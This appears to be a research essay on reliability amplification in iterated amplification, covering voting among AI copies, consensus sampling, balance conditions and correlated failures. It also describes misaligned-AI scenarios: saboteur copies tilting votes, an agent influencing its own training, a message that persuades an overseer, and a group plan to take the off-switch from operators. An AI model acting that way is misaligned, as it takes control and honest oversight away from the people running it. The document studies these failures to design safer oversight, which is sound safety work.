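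Repeated votes leave even less time for the problem. At q = 0.1, reducing the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion takes six rounds. If each round uses a third of the remaining time, only about 9% is left for the problem, or 42 minutes of an eight-hour day. The builder could shorten the discussions, but good copies would then have less chance to notice a bad plan, so q would probably rise and the group would need more rounds. Voting therefore makes the group less capable than its members could be, and further capability amplification has to make up for the loss.

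### Comparing probabilities instead of arguments

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models without discussion. The method is meant for harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a security hole planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. Detecting these can be provably hard, so good agents might miss them however long they argued.

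Their method uses the fact that a language model can calculate how likely it was to write any text, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece. If a second model was about as likely as the first to write the same text, using the text is about as safe as relying on the second model, even if the first is malicious.

Suppose that there are m models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. A program does the following:

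1. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the m models would have produced this output.
3. It divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all m, and accepts the output with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

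Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If each has a 2% chance of producing a certain output, the program always accepts that output when it is drawn. If instead the bad model produces a flawed output 30% of the time and each safe model would produce it one time in a million, the program draws it in about 10% of rounds. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million and the average of all three is about 10%, so the program accepts the output only once in 100,000 draws. The flawed output therefore gets through in one round in a million, as often as if a safe model had been working alone. If the bad model produced it more often, the acceptance rate would fall in proportion, so it would get through no more often.

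In each round, the probability of returning any particular output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is never more than the average for the s safest models. Over R rounds, it follows that

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average chance of an unsafe output among the s safest models

Kalai and colleagues' bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write a definition down. It also doesn't depend on how capable the bad models are, which removes the balanced-ability condition, and it doesn't require the safe models to recognise a bad output.

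For a group of three with one bad member, q is then zero if the good members never produce bad actions, and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². But this works only if the bad copy assigns different probabilities from the good ones. Three copies of a single model all assign the same probability to any given answer, so the program accepts whatever it draws. If the model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, the failure rate stays at 1%, and Christiano's counterexample still stands. Consensus sampling needs models that differ before they answer, for example because different teams trained them.

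The safe models also have to be similar enough for the program to accept an output. Kalai and colleagues measure this similarity by the models' overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0.

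With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 1% after 44. With 44 rounds, the guarantee allows 44 times the risk of the safe models, so a target of one failure in a billion answers requires safe models that fail less than once in 44 billion. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) said that the method suits harms that a well-aligned model would almost never cause. If users can trick a model into misbehaving 5% of the time, a guarantee of ten times that rate is of little use.

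Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would have returned an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. They described this as a sanity check, and with 30 prompts the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. Both ordinary sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped perfectly.

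The outputs of separately trained models may hardly overlap. Small differences in style, such as a preference for certain punctuation, can add up over a long text until neither model would have written what the other wrote. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by identical methods had little overlap. They suggest letting large models give hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, so that the outputs are more alike. Overlap is also easier to achieve with short answers. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to disconnect a server, safe models that favor the same answer overlap a great deal.

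So the agreement condition still applies, but in a different form. The models no longer need to recognise each other's good answers, but they must have been fairly likely to give the same ones. Like a group that acts only on shared plans, the program may discard the best answer because only one model could have found it. The models don't spend time arguing, but rejected outputs and abstentions have their own drawbacks.

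*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too often and proposes a variant that always answers. If every round ends in rejection, the program returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. This makes the system more useful but can't solve the underlying problem. If no two models would ever give the same answer, each candidate has only one model's support, and a program that has to answer may return the bad model's answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any given set of models, no method can abstain less than theirs without a higher worst-case risk. The proof for the variant assumes the fallback is negligibly rare, but if the program accepts only 1% of draws and runs ten rounds, it uses the fallback 90% of the time.

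Sequences of decisions remain an unsolved problem. Comparing probabilities at each step requires every model to be given the same history, so a plan that exists only in one agent's private notes is as much of a problem here as in a vote. Models that reason at length before acting are also hard to compare, because countless chains of reasoning can lead to the same action, and the program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

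Kalai and colleagues leave repeated use by agents as an open question. They proved that a bad model's influence over one response amounts to choosing among R outputs drawn from the safe models, or choosing to abstain. With R = 1, the bad model has two options per response, so over 30 responses it can choose among about a billion paths, as many as the saboteur who tilted 30 votes.

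## Alternating reliability gains with capability gains

Voting makes a group of agents more reliable but less capable, and capability amplification does the reverse. Christiano hoped that a builder could alternate the two and improve both reliability and capability. Whether this works depends on how much each operation improves one and reduces the other.

### The balance condition

Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. If a round combines ten calls and any one failure spoils the answer, R′ is about 10.

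A builder who votes n times and amplifies capability m times ends up with a more capable system if

mΔ′ > nΔ

The system is also more reliable if R^n is greater than R′^m. Taking logarithms gives

n log R > m log R′

Both conditions hold when m/n is greater than Δ/Δ′ and smaller than log R/log R′. The builder can find such a ratio only if Δ/Δ′ is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

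Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability given up, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale. The right side is the capability lost in regaining that unit. Alternating gives a net gain in capability only if the left side is larger.

Suppose a capability step adds 3 points and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a vote subtracts 1 point and divides the failure rate by 3.3, as it does when q = 0.1. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.9, so the condition holds. One capability step and two votes add 1 point and reduce the failure rate by 10%. If a vote subtracts 2 points, the right side is 3.8, and no schedule improves both capability and reliability.

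The table shows how much a capability step must gain, as a multiple of the capability lost in a vote, for various values of q. It assumes that failures are much rarer than captures.

| Capture probability, q | R | Gain needed from a ten-call step | Gain needed from a thousand-call step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.7 times the cost of a vote | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 times | 5.7 times |
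| 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 times | 13.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 22 times | 66 times |

A thousand-call step multiplies the failure rate by as much as three ten-call steps in a row, so it needs to add three times as much capability as one ten-call step. If it adds less, ten-call steps give more capability for the same increase in the failure rate.

Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He gave no estimates for the four quantities. He also considered a capability step that doesn't make failures more common, which would need no separate vote. But designing one is at least as hard as solving both problems, so he preferred to work on them separately.

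The condition treats capability as a single number, but in a 2017 post Christiano described it as a structure in which two agents often can't be ranked, because each can do something the other can't. The group may lose a particular ability by voting, such as acting on a hunch that one member can't explain to the others. A thousand more calls might make the group better at everything else without restoring the lost ability. The builder would then have to check the condition separately for every ability that matters.

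### How small the failure rate has to be

If a lone bad copy never wins, the vote reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², so R is 1/(3ε). As failures become rarer, R grows and the capability lost per unit of reliability, Δ/log R, falls towards zero. The condition must therefore hold once ε is small enough, however much capability a vote loses.

Christiano argued that some fixed number of capability steps makes up for the capability lost in one vote. Together, these steps multiply the failure rate by a constant that doesn't depend on ε. A quadratic vote divides the rate by a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks, so for small enough ε, the vote lowers the failure rate more than the steps raise it.

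Suppose that it takes two steps, each of which multiplies the failure rate by ten. If the rate just before the vote is ε, it is about 3ε² after the vote and 300ε² after the two steps. The cycle reduces the rate only if 300ε² < ε, or

ε < 1/300

Just after the vote, the same threshold is 3 × (1/300)², or 1/30,000, so it matters when the builder measures. An agent that fails once in a thousand calls is reliable enough if it is about to vote. But if a group that has just voted fails that often, two capability steps will raise its failure rate to about 10%, and the next cycle will make it worse.

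The next table follows three agents through repeated cycles. The rates are those just before each vote, using the exact formulas.

| Cycles completed | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.3% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.22% | 0.0027% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 0.14% | 0.00002% |

The first agent's failure rate is only three times the threshold, but the agent is useless after three cycles. The second agent's rate is just below the threshold, and it improves slowly at first. Agents far below the threshold improve very quickly, because each cycle squares the ratio of the failure rate to 1/300.

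With m capability steps per vote, the threshold is 1/(3R′^m), so it falls quickly when small gains per step make more steps necessary. If a ten-call step gains only a fifth of the capability lost in a vote, the builder needs six steps for a net gain, and the agent has to fail less than once in three million calls. Larger steps also lower the threshold. Two steps of 1,000 calls each give the same threshold of one in three million, so even an agent that fails once in a million calls would get worse. If one 1,000-call step gained enough to make up for a vote, the threshold would be one in 3,000, and the same agent would easily meet it.

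This calculation assumes that distillation copies the combined system perfectly. Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits how far the failure rate can fall. To see the effect, suppose that every distillation adds new failures at a rate d. In the two-step cycle, the second capability step multiplies the failures from the first distillation by ten, and the second distillation adds d again. The rate before the next vote is then about

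300ε² + 11d

If d is above about 1/13,200, the rate grows from any starting point. If d is one in a million, the rate settles at about 11 in a million just before each vote. A final vote would reduce this to about 4 in ten billion if the builder used the voting group directly instead of distilling it again.

Yudkowsky doubted that imperfect imitation would keep d low. In the critique that MIRI published in May 2018, he asked how quickly the guarantee of good behaviour would weaken as copies became less exact. He thought that a copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would be fairly safe, but that one that merely passed for human in conversation could hide anything a human can't detect. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes, and hoped that inspection by a smarter overseer and training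 for worst-case behaviour would prevent dishonest ones, which are the only mistakes that count towards d in the formula above.

### When a lone bad copy sometimes wins

If one bad copy can defeat two good ones with probability q, the vote leaves a failure rate of about 3qε + 3ε², and two tenfold steps raise this to 300qε + 300ε². The cycle now reduces the failure rate only if

ε < 1/300 − q

If q is 1/300 or more, no agent is reliable enough for a cycle with only one round of voting. At q = 0.1, for example, each cycle multiplies a small failure rate by 30, whether it starts at one in a thousand or one in a billion. Four rounds of voting would be enough, since they cut the failure rate to 0.8% of its starting value and the two capability steps then raise it to 81% of that starting value. But this takes 81 copies, and the two capability steps must add more capability than the four rounds of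 voting remove.

Christiano thought this linear case was more likely, because good agents won't always reach agreement or recognise a bad proposal. He hoped the constant factor would be very good. Even a very small q limits R to 1/(3q), or about 333 if q is one in a thousand.

More votes also increase the compute needed for training. Each distillation replaces the whole group with one fast agent, so the number of copies doesn't grow from cycle to cycle. But the builder has to run the slow group many times to train the fast agent. In 2017, Christiano gave an example of an overhead he would be happy with, in which making training robust adds 10% to the compute and the builder consults the slow system once for every 10,000 calls to the agent in training. If the slow system uses a thousand times as much compute per call, consulting it adds another 10%, for a total of 20%.

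Replacing every call inside the slow system with a group of three would raise the total to 40%, not counting discussion. Groups of 81 would raise it to 820%. In *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, Christiano wrote that a constant overhead of one or ten times what an unaligned system requires would make him pessimistic. He was aiming for a proportional overhead that shrinks towards zero as systems grow. So a vote with q = 0.1 might satisfy the balance condition and still add too much overhead, unless the builder could consult the slow system much less often.

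A long series of agents also adds to the training time, because the builder has to train each one. Christiano suggested that earlier agents might need less training, and calculated that the whole series would take only 25% longer to train than the last agent alone if each took a fifth as long as the next. He also considered merging the series into one agent that learns continuously from a slower system made of its own copies. This would probably be more practical, but the agent could then influence its own training, and a manipulated reward might reinforce further manipulation. The builder would also have no clear point between cycles to check that the failure rate had fallen.

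### Where ALBA puts the vote

The ALBA code covers the whole cycle of alternating reliability and capability gains. In *alba*, the project's documentation, Christiano describes it as a candidate scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner. It takes a human and a number of rounds as input, and is supposed to return an agent that is aligned with the human but much smarter.

Each round turns the current agent into a voting group of three, uses that group as the building block for capability amplification, and trains a new agent on the result. ALBA amplifies capability with a procedure called HCH, in which an agent can pass parts of a question to fresh copies of itself. For example, an agent asked whether a server is safe might receive the server's log as a closed attachment, open one part of it, and ask a new copy about another part. If the same starting copy is asked a second question,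 it has no memory of the first. This fits the model of independent failures, because a copy that fails can affect the others only through what it writes.

When the vote is quadratic, voting before combining calls gives a lower failure rate than voting afterward. With ten calls per answer, voting on each call gives a failure rate of about 10 × 3ε², or 30ε². Combining ten calls and then voting among three such combinations gives about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². Both orders use thirty agents. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, the exact rates are 0.3% and 2.6%. With a linear vote, the order makes no difference as long as q stays the same.

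But voting first relies on the counting program ten times instead of once. If that program fails with probability v, the failure rates are about 10v + 30ε² for voting first and v + 300ε² for the other order, so voting first is better only if v < 30ε². This is easy to satisfy when ε is 1%, but when ε is one in a million, v has to be below 3 in 100 billion. A builder whose agents become very reliable may therefore do better to vote less often, on larger pieces of work.

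Experiments with ALBA can't settle such questions because it has no real learning algorithm. Christiano used stand-ins for the powerful AI it would need, and warned that ALBA had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely wouldn't be aligned if used with such AI. One version does run, with a learner that memorises answers and asks again whenever it meets something new, but he implied that users would struggle to get it to do anything. The code specifies the exact order of operations but not the values of R, R′, Δ or Δ′.

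### Imitation and reinforcement learning

How much explicit voting a builder needs depends partly on how the fast agent learns. An agent that learns by imitation copies the slow system's failures along with its skills, and the next round of capability amplification multiplies those failures. Christiano considered reliability amplification necessary for a scheme like ALBA if it uses imitation, alone or with reinforcement learning.

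In pure reinforcement learning, the slow system acts as an overseer that rates the agent's actions, and the agent learns to choose whatever gets the highest rating on average. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1. An honest overseer would give 0.9 to a good plan for defending the network and 0 to a plan that sabotages it. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and then gives the worst possible ratings, 0 for the good plan and 1 for the sabotage, the good plan averages 0.891 and the sabotage 0.01. The failures shift each average by at most 0.01, so an agent that learns these averages still always picks the good plan.

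More generally, if the honest ratings of two actions differ by g, an overseer that fails with probability ε can't reverse their order as long as

(1 − ε)g > ε

For a failure rate of 1%, g only has to exceed about 0.0101. Christiano described this as a built-in form of reliability amplification. It works like a vote with a very large number of voters, because the agent learns from the average of many ratings.

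The protection is weaker against subtle harm. If an honest overseer would rate a slightly dangerous plan only 0.005 below a safe one, a 1% failure rate is enough to put the dangerous plan ahead. The ratings also need a fixed range, because a failing overseer that could award a million points would outweigh all the honest ratings.

Another limit is how precisely the agent learns. Christiano pointed out that an agent that hasn't solved its learning problem exactly may keep some probability of making a bad decision, and that capability amplification could make this probability too large. Suppose training always leaves the agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing sabotage. An overseer built from a thousand calls to that agent fails up to 9.5% of the time, but it can still train the next agent to tell good plans from sabotage, so the failure rate doesn't compound from round to round. If the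 chance is instead one in a thousand, the overseer fails up to 63% of the time, and its ratings can favour sabotage over the good plan.

The argument also holds only if the overseer's failures are spread evenly over the actions it rates. If one particular message always persuades the overseer to give it full marks, its average rating is 1 instead of 0.01, and a learner that searches for high ratings may well find it. Christiano has suggested keeping the learner close to what an imitator would do, but he called such remedies tricky and thought builders would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway.

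Richard Möhn set out to test some of this. In *Announcing the Farlamp project* (Farlamp is short for "failures in RL-based amplification"), he planned to take the system behind OpenAI's toy experiments, convert it from supervised learning on the overseer's answers to reinforcement learning, and deliberately make the overseer fail. He wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate, and whether iterated amplification needs an explicit vote in practice. Christiano funded the work. Möhn later added an intermediate stage, in which he would introduce failures into the original supervised system before converting it.

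*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports his first set of experiments, which used a version of the supervised system small enough to train quickly on his own computer. The learner became more reliable than the overseer that trained it, which he found encouraging. The other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He said the experiments didn't yield many insights, but he was glad to find the mistakes before running anything more expensive. He left AI alignment research in 2020. The project files include an analysis of how to convert the system to reinforcement learning, but list no results from a converted version.

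The encouraging result seems to conflict with the claim that imitators copy failures. A likely explanation is that each toy problem has a single correct answer. If an overseer gives that answer 99% of the time and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time, a learner that always gives the most probable answer will be right every time, just as if it had taken a majority vote over many of the overseer's answers. Choosing the most probable answer wouldn't help in Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one, where all the answers are equally probable. A learner that reproduced the overseer's whole range of behaviour would still copy the rare failures. The failures in the toy problems were wrong answers to puzzles, so the experiment couldn't show how a learner treats an overseer that is trying to mislead it.

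### Errors that no copy can see

All these calculations count failures that a good copy could in principle notice. In a late entry to *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter called lucarade grants that the vote works as intended but argues that iterated amplification would still fail because of errors too small for any copy to detect.

The argument is that the fast agent sees what the human and the assistants do, but not the memories that led the human to do it. It therefore learns to behave corrigibly without learning what corrigibility is, and its behaviour is slightly wrong in ways that show up only in unfamiliar situations. In the next round, thousands of copies carry this error into their work, and the agent that learns from them picks it up in many forms. A vote among the copies can't remove the error, because it looks like correct behaviour to each of them. Voting keeps each new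 agent close to the previous one, but over successive rounds the agents still drift away from what the human wanted.

lucarade compares this to a random walk with extremely small steps, thousands of them per round. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the details. Suppose each step covers 1% of the distance to the point where the agent stops being corrigible. If every step goes in the same direction, 100 steps are enough. If the directions are random, the agent has typically covered only 10% of the distance after 100 steps and needs about 10,000 to go all the way. At a thousand steps per round, that would still take only ten rounds.

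Christiano expects corrigible agents to repair some of the damage. If every step also removes a tenth of the distortion so far, the total levels off at about 10% of the distance, even if all the steps go in the same direction. But agents can repair only the errors that somebody notices, and lucarade expects these distortions to stay hidden.

lucarade's case also has a weak point, because it presents five problems and says that all five are necessary for the failure. These are scarce training data, the multiplication of hidden errors, the loss of information about the human's reasons, the lack of any prior concept of corrigibility, and a world that changes until learned habits no longer fit. If they really are all necessary, solving any one would be enough. Collecting more human data in each round might do it, although lucarade thinks that gathering a reasonable amount would occupy many experts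 for years.

Christiano had listed errors that amplification makes worse as one of the obstacles that might make his approach fail. In the same thread, he also answered a related objection from another commenter, who had argued that each level of the system has to recognise which questions it can handle, and that overconfidence at any level could cause a safety failure. Adding levels indefinitely is safe only if the chance of such a failure falls quickly enough from one level to the next. For example, if it starts at 1% and halves at each level, the total never exceeds 2%.

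Christiano accepted that the questions would change as the system grew, and that the builder would need a guarantee about questions nobody could yet sample. But he thought a wrong guess about what the operator wants was dangerous only if the agent failed to treat it as provisional or did something irreversible. He was optimistic that a smarter agent would recognise these mistakes, and that it would be easy enough to train a model never to make them, though he added that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

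This also partly answers lucarade. In iterated amplification, the system that trains each new agent is more capable than that agent, so it may notice errors that the agent's own copies would miss. But it consists of copies of the previous agent, which may have the same blind spots. Asking for solutions by several different methods and treating any disagreement as a warning, as the thread also suggests, would help more here than a vote among identical copies. An error that goes unnoticed with one method may show up when another method gives a different answer.

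### Groups of corrigible agents

The other major objection concerns the capability step. Yudkowsky argued that a group can go wrong even when every member is good, but multiplying a failure rate by R′ assumes that a group goes wrong only if one of its members does.

Yudkowsky based this on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling slips of paper. Together, the man and the rules hold a conversation in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky concluded that the man can't influence it either. If the conversation is about what to order in a restaurant, the man's own taste in food is irrelevant. In the same way, good people who each carry out one small step of a huge computation can't make the computation good, because none of them knows what it is for.

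As a test, he imagined agents that each live for one day. They start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a succession of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses fairly advanced calculus, without blindly running a program they didn't understand. If they did run such a program, their good intentions would have no effect on what it did. If the program were also much smarter than the agents and aimed to win their approval, he expected it would manipulate them.

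Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the principle that a system with aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever plan scores best. He aimed to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that the scheme would then face its original problem again. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces that someone understands, and he hoped to settle it by testing specific tasks.

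He has also named two ways a group of corrigible agents could become incorrigible. One is selection among the ideas that pass between members. Suppose the copies defending a network exchange thousands of messages and forward the urgent-sounding ones most. Over time, the kinds of messages that are forwarded most fill the group. Christiano worried that such patterns could grow into something that pursues its own goals, even though no member meant any harm.

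The other is optimisation that the group sets up by accident. One copy asks what the company wants and gets the honest answer that it wants its servers to stay online. Another asks which action would best achieve this and gets the equally honest answer that it is to remove the staff's ability to switch the servers off. Each question was reasonable, but the group has produced a plan to take control away from its operator.

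Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification could probably deal with the first problem, because a builder can apply them to whole groups as well as to individuals. If a harmful pattern takes hold by chance in one group out of a thousand, a vote among three groups can reject that group's proposals. This works only while the groups are separate, since a pattern that spreads between members could also spread between groups when they discuss a proposal before voting.

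Voting helps much less with the second problem. Three groups that ask the same two questions will probably reach the same plan, and each will approve the others' proposals unless somebody asks how the operator would feel about losing the off-switch. If this happens in one answer out of a thousand, always on the same questions, the failure rate stays at about one in a thousand however reliable the individual agents become, and the balance condition no longer describes what the vote can achieve. Christiano concluded that the human who designs the process has to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, and avoid them. He wrote that an existing human might manage this by being paranoid, but he was optimistic mainly because he expected progress on the theory.

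## When the failure rate depends on the input

Voting also seems to need the agent to have a small probability of failure on every input, as a commenter pointed out when Christiano's post reappeared on the Alignment Forum in early 2019. If the agent is very likely to fail on some question, most of the copies will probably fail on it and outvote the rest, so voting makes failure on that question more likely.

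The commenter was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who mentioned the comment in his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. He partly answered his own objection by noting that Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification, so reliability amplification had to be about a chance of becoming incorrigible that doesn't depend on the question. Christiano made the same distinction. If a clever argument persuades one copy of him to sabotage a project, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

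This left Shah unsure where such failures could come from. He would expect an agent to become incorrigible in response to some particular input. If no input is dangerous, because the agent only ever sees questions too small to contain anything harmful and capability amplification keeps it that way, then the agent should never fail and ε would be zero.

The contents page of Christiano's series *Iterated Amplification* (2018) lists only one comment on the post, so he seems not to have answered there. A week later, Shah wrote that he had the same confusion about security amplification.

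### Where random failures could come from

Some failures may come from chance. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question may get an honest answer a thousand times and a dishonest one once. Fresh copies make these choices independently, as the mathematical model requires. But the odds of a bad answer surely differ between questions. A request to check one line of a log file leaves less room for deception than a question about whether to shut the agent down.

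Training is also partly random. Suppose 1% of training runs produce an agent with bad motives, which it acts on whatever the question. This failure is all-or-nothing and doesn't depend on the input, and Christiano's definition covers it because the definition concerns a distribution over policies. However, copies of one trained agent are either all good or all bad, so a vote among them fails 1% of the time, just like a single copy. To get independent failures, the builder would have to train three agents separately, and even then the runs might fail for the same reason if they used the same data.

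Hardware faults come closest to being independent of the input, because a stray memory error can occur during any question. But such an error is more likely to produce gibberish than a plan for sabotage, and good copies would easily reject gibberish.

So most failures that a vote has to deal with will probably be more likely on some inputs than others. Shah also asked whether reliability amplification would still be necessary if techniques for improving worst-case performance worked perfectly. These include searching for inputs that make the agent misbehave and training it to handle them. If they worked perfectly, there would be no failures left to outvote. But imperfect techniques could make voting more useful. If training reduced the failure rate on a dangerous question from 90% to 5%, a vote among three copies could reduce it to 0.7%.

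### A vote on safe and dangerous inputs

Let p(x) be the probability that the agent fails on input x. The failure rate ε is the average of p(x) over the inputs the agent receives.

Under Christiano's definition, an agent that is ε-close to benign fails with probability at most ε on every input, not just on average. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of inputs and always fails on the rest has an average failure rate of 1%. But because it follows a single policy that isn't benign, its distance from a benign distribution is 1, the largest possible value.

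To isolate the effect of the input, assume that a lone bad copy never wins, so q = 0. Assume also that the copies fail independently of each other once the input is fixed. The group then fails on the input x with probability 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³. This is less than p(x) if p(x) is below one half, and more if it is above. The group's overall failure rate is the average over inputs,

E[3p(x)² − 2p(x)³]

where E stands for the average. The average of p(x)² equals ε² plus the variance of p(x), which measures how widely the failure rate varies between inputs. If p(x) is small everywhere, the group's failure rate is therefore about

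3ε² + 3 × variance of p(x)

The spread of p(x) matters as much as its mean. When failures are rare, it can easily matter more, because ε² is then tiny.

The table compares five agents that all fail about 1% of the time on average. As before, a second round holds a vote among three groups of three.

| How the agent fails | One vote | Two rounds | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 0.03% | 0.00003% | 0 |
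| 10% of the time on 10% of inputs | 0.28% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Always on 0.1% of inputs, and 0.9% of the time on the rest | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| Always on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% of the time on 1.11% of inputs | 1.08% | 1.11% | 1.11% |

The vote makes the first agent's failures more than thirty times rarer. It doesn't help the agent that always fails on 1% of inputs, because every copy fails on those inputs. The last agent gives a good answer to the dangerous inputs one time in ten, but the vote usually discards it, so the failure rate on those inputs rises from 90% to 97%.

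Shah was therefore right that voting can make failures more common, but it can't make them much more common. The worst case for three copies is an agent that fails 75% of the time on its dangerous inputs. The vote then raises its overall failure rate by one eighth, for instance from 1% to 1.125%. A larger group can raise the rate further but can never double it. The vote fails only when more than half of the copies fail, so a group can't fail 2% of the time unless its members fail more than 1% of the time. The greater danger is that a builder who assumes independent failures will expect a failure rate of 0.03% when the actual rate is 1%.

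With repeated votes, the failure rate approaches zero on every input where p(x) is below one half and 100% on every input where p(x) is above one half. The overall failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs on which a single copy fails more often than not, and adding copies cannot reduce this share.

If a lone bad copy sometimes wins the vote, voting makes failure more likely on a wider range of inputs. When a lone bad copy wins with probability q = 0.1, for example, this happens wherever p(x) is above 41%.

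### The repeat-failure probability

One number summarises much of this. The repeat-failure probability, c, is the probability that a second sample fails on an input on which a first sample has failed. Two samples both fail on the input x with probability p(x)², so

c = E[p(x)²]/ε = ε + (variance of p(x))/ε

If p(x) is the same for every input, the variance is zero and c equals ε, so a first failure is no evidence about the second sample. Otherwise, c is larger than ε. It is 1 if the agent always fails on some inputs and never on the rest.

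Since E[p(x)²] = cε, the group's failure rate is

3cε − 2E[p(x)³] ≈ 3cε

The approximation is good when c is small and no inputs are close to certain failure. For the agent that fails 10% of the time on 10% of inputs, c is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.3%, while the exact value is 0.28%.

If some inputs do cause near-certain failure, the approximation is too high, but the true rate never falls below cε, because 3p² − 2p³ is at least p² for any probability p. A vote among three copies therefore removes at most a fraction 1 − c of the failures. If c is 0.9, at least 90% of the failures remain, even if a lone bad copy never wins the vote.

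When lone bad copies sometimes do win, the group's failure rate is about

3(q + c)ε

so the vote makes failures rarer by a factor of about 1/(3(q + c)). The earlier limit of about 1 in 3,000 on q, for going from one failure in a million to one in a billion with a single vote, therefore applies to q + c. The quadratic reduction, which made alternating votes and capability steps look almost certain to work for small enough ε, requires more than good copies that always recognise each other's proposals. It also requires c to shrink along with ε, and making failures rarer doesn't guarantee that. An agent that fails on one input in a million, but always on that input, has a c of 1.

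Repeated voting can overcome a moderate q but not always a moderate c. The second and third agents in the table have almost the same repeat-failure probability, about 0.1. The first vote helps the third agent more, but its failure rate then levels off at 0.1%, while the second agent's keeps falling. The first vote removes most of the third agent's scattered failures but leaves those on inputs where it always fails, so c rises from 0.11 to 0.81 for the groups in the second round. A builder who measured c only once, before the first vote, would greatly overestimate how much the second vote helps.

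Clustered failures weaken the vote, but they can also slow the growth in failures that made a vote necessary. The earlier calculation, in which ten calls with a 1% failure rate produce at least one failure 9.6% of the time, assumed that the calls fail independently. If the agent instead always fails on one topic that makes up 1% of its work, never fails on others, and all ten calls behind an answer concern the same topic, then the calls fail together or not at all, and the combined answer still fails only 1% of the time. But a builder can't rely on this, because breaking a large question into different smaller ones gives the system more chances to encounter a dangerous input.

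### Programs that fail together

Software engineers reached the same formula in the 1980s. They had hoped to make programs reliable by having several programmers write the same program independently, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. This had worked for hardware, where components tend to wear out at different times. Programs instead fail because of mistakes in their design.

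Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For any input x, some proportion θ(x) of their programs would give a wrong answer. A builder picks an odd number N of these programs at random, and a perfect voter returns the majority result. For three programs, the average failure rate is the average of 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³ over inputs, which is the formula above with θ(x) in place of p(x).

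They then proved that the programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for every input that occurs in use. For two programs, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance of θ(x). Independently written programs can therefore have correlated failures because some inputs are harder to handle than others, even if the programmers don't copy from each other or coordinate their mistakes.

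Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe all this, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The two agents with nearly equal values of c but very different results are an example.

They also asked whether adding versions always helps or whether there is a best number. The same formula shows that there can be a best number. For example, an agent might fail 60% of the time on 1% of inputs and 10% of the time on another 10% of inputs, for an average failure rate of 1.6%.

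| Copies in the vote | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60% |
| 3 | 0.93% |
| 5 | 0.77% |
| 7 | 0.737% |
| 9 | 0.742% |
| 25 | 0.85% |
| Very many | 1% |

Extra copies reduce failures on inputs with a 10% failure rate and increase them on inputs with a 60% rate. With seven copies, failures on the first group have almost disappeared, so adding more mostly increases failures on the second.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether real programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier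 experiment had exposed.

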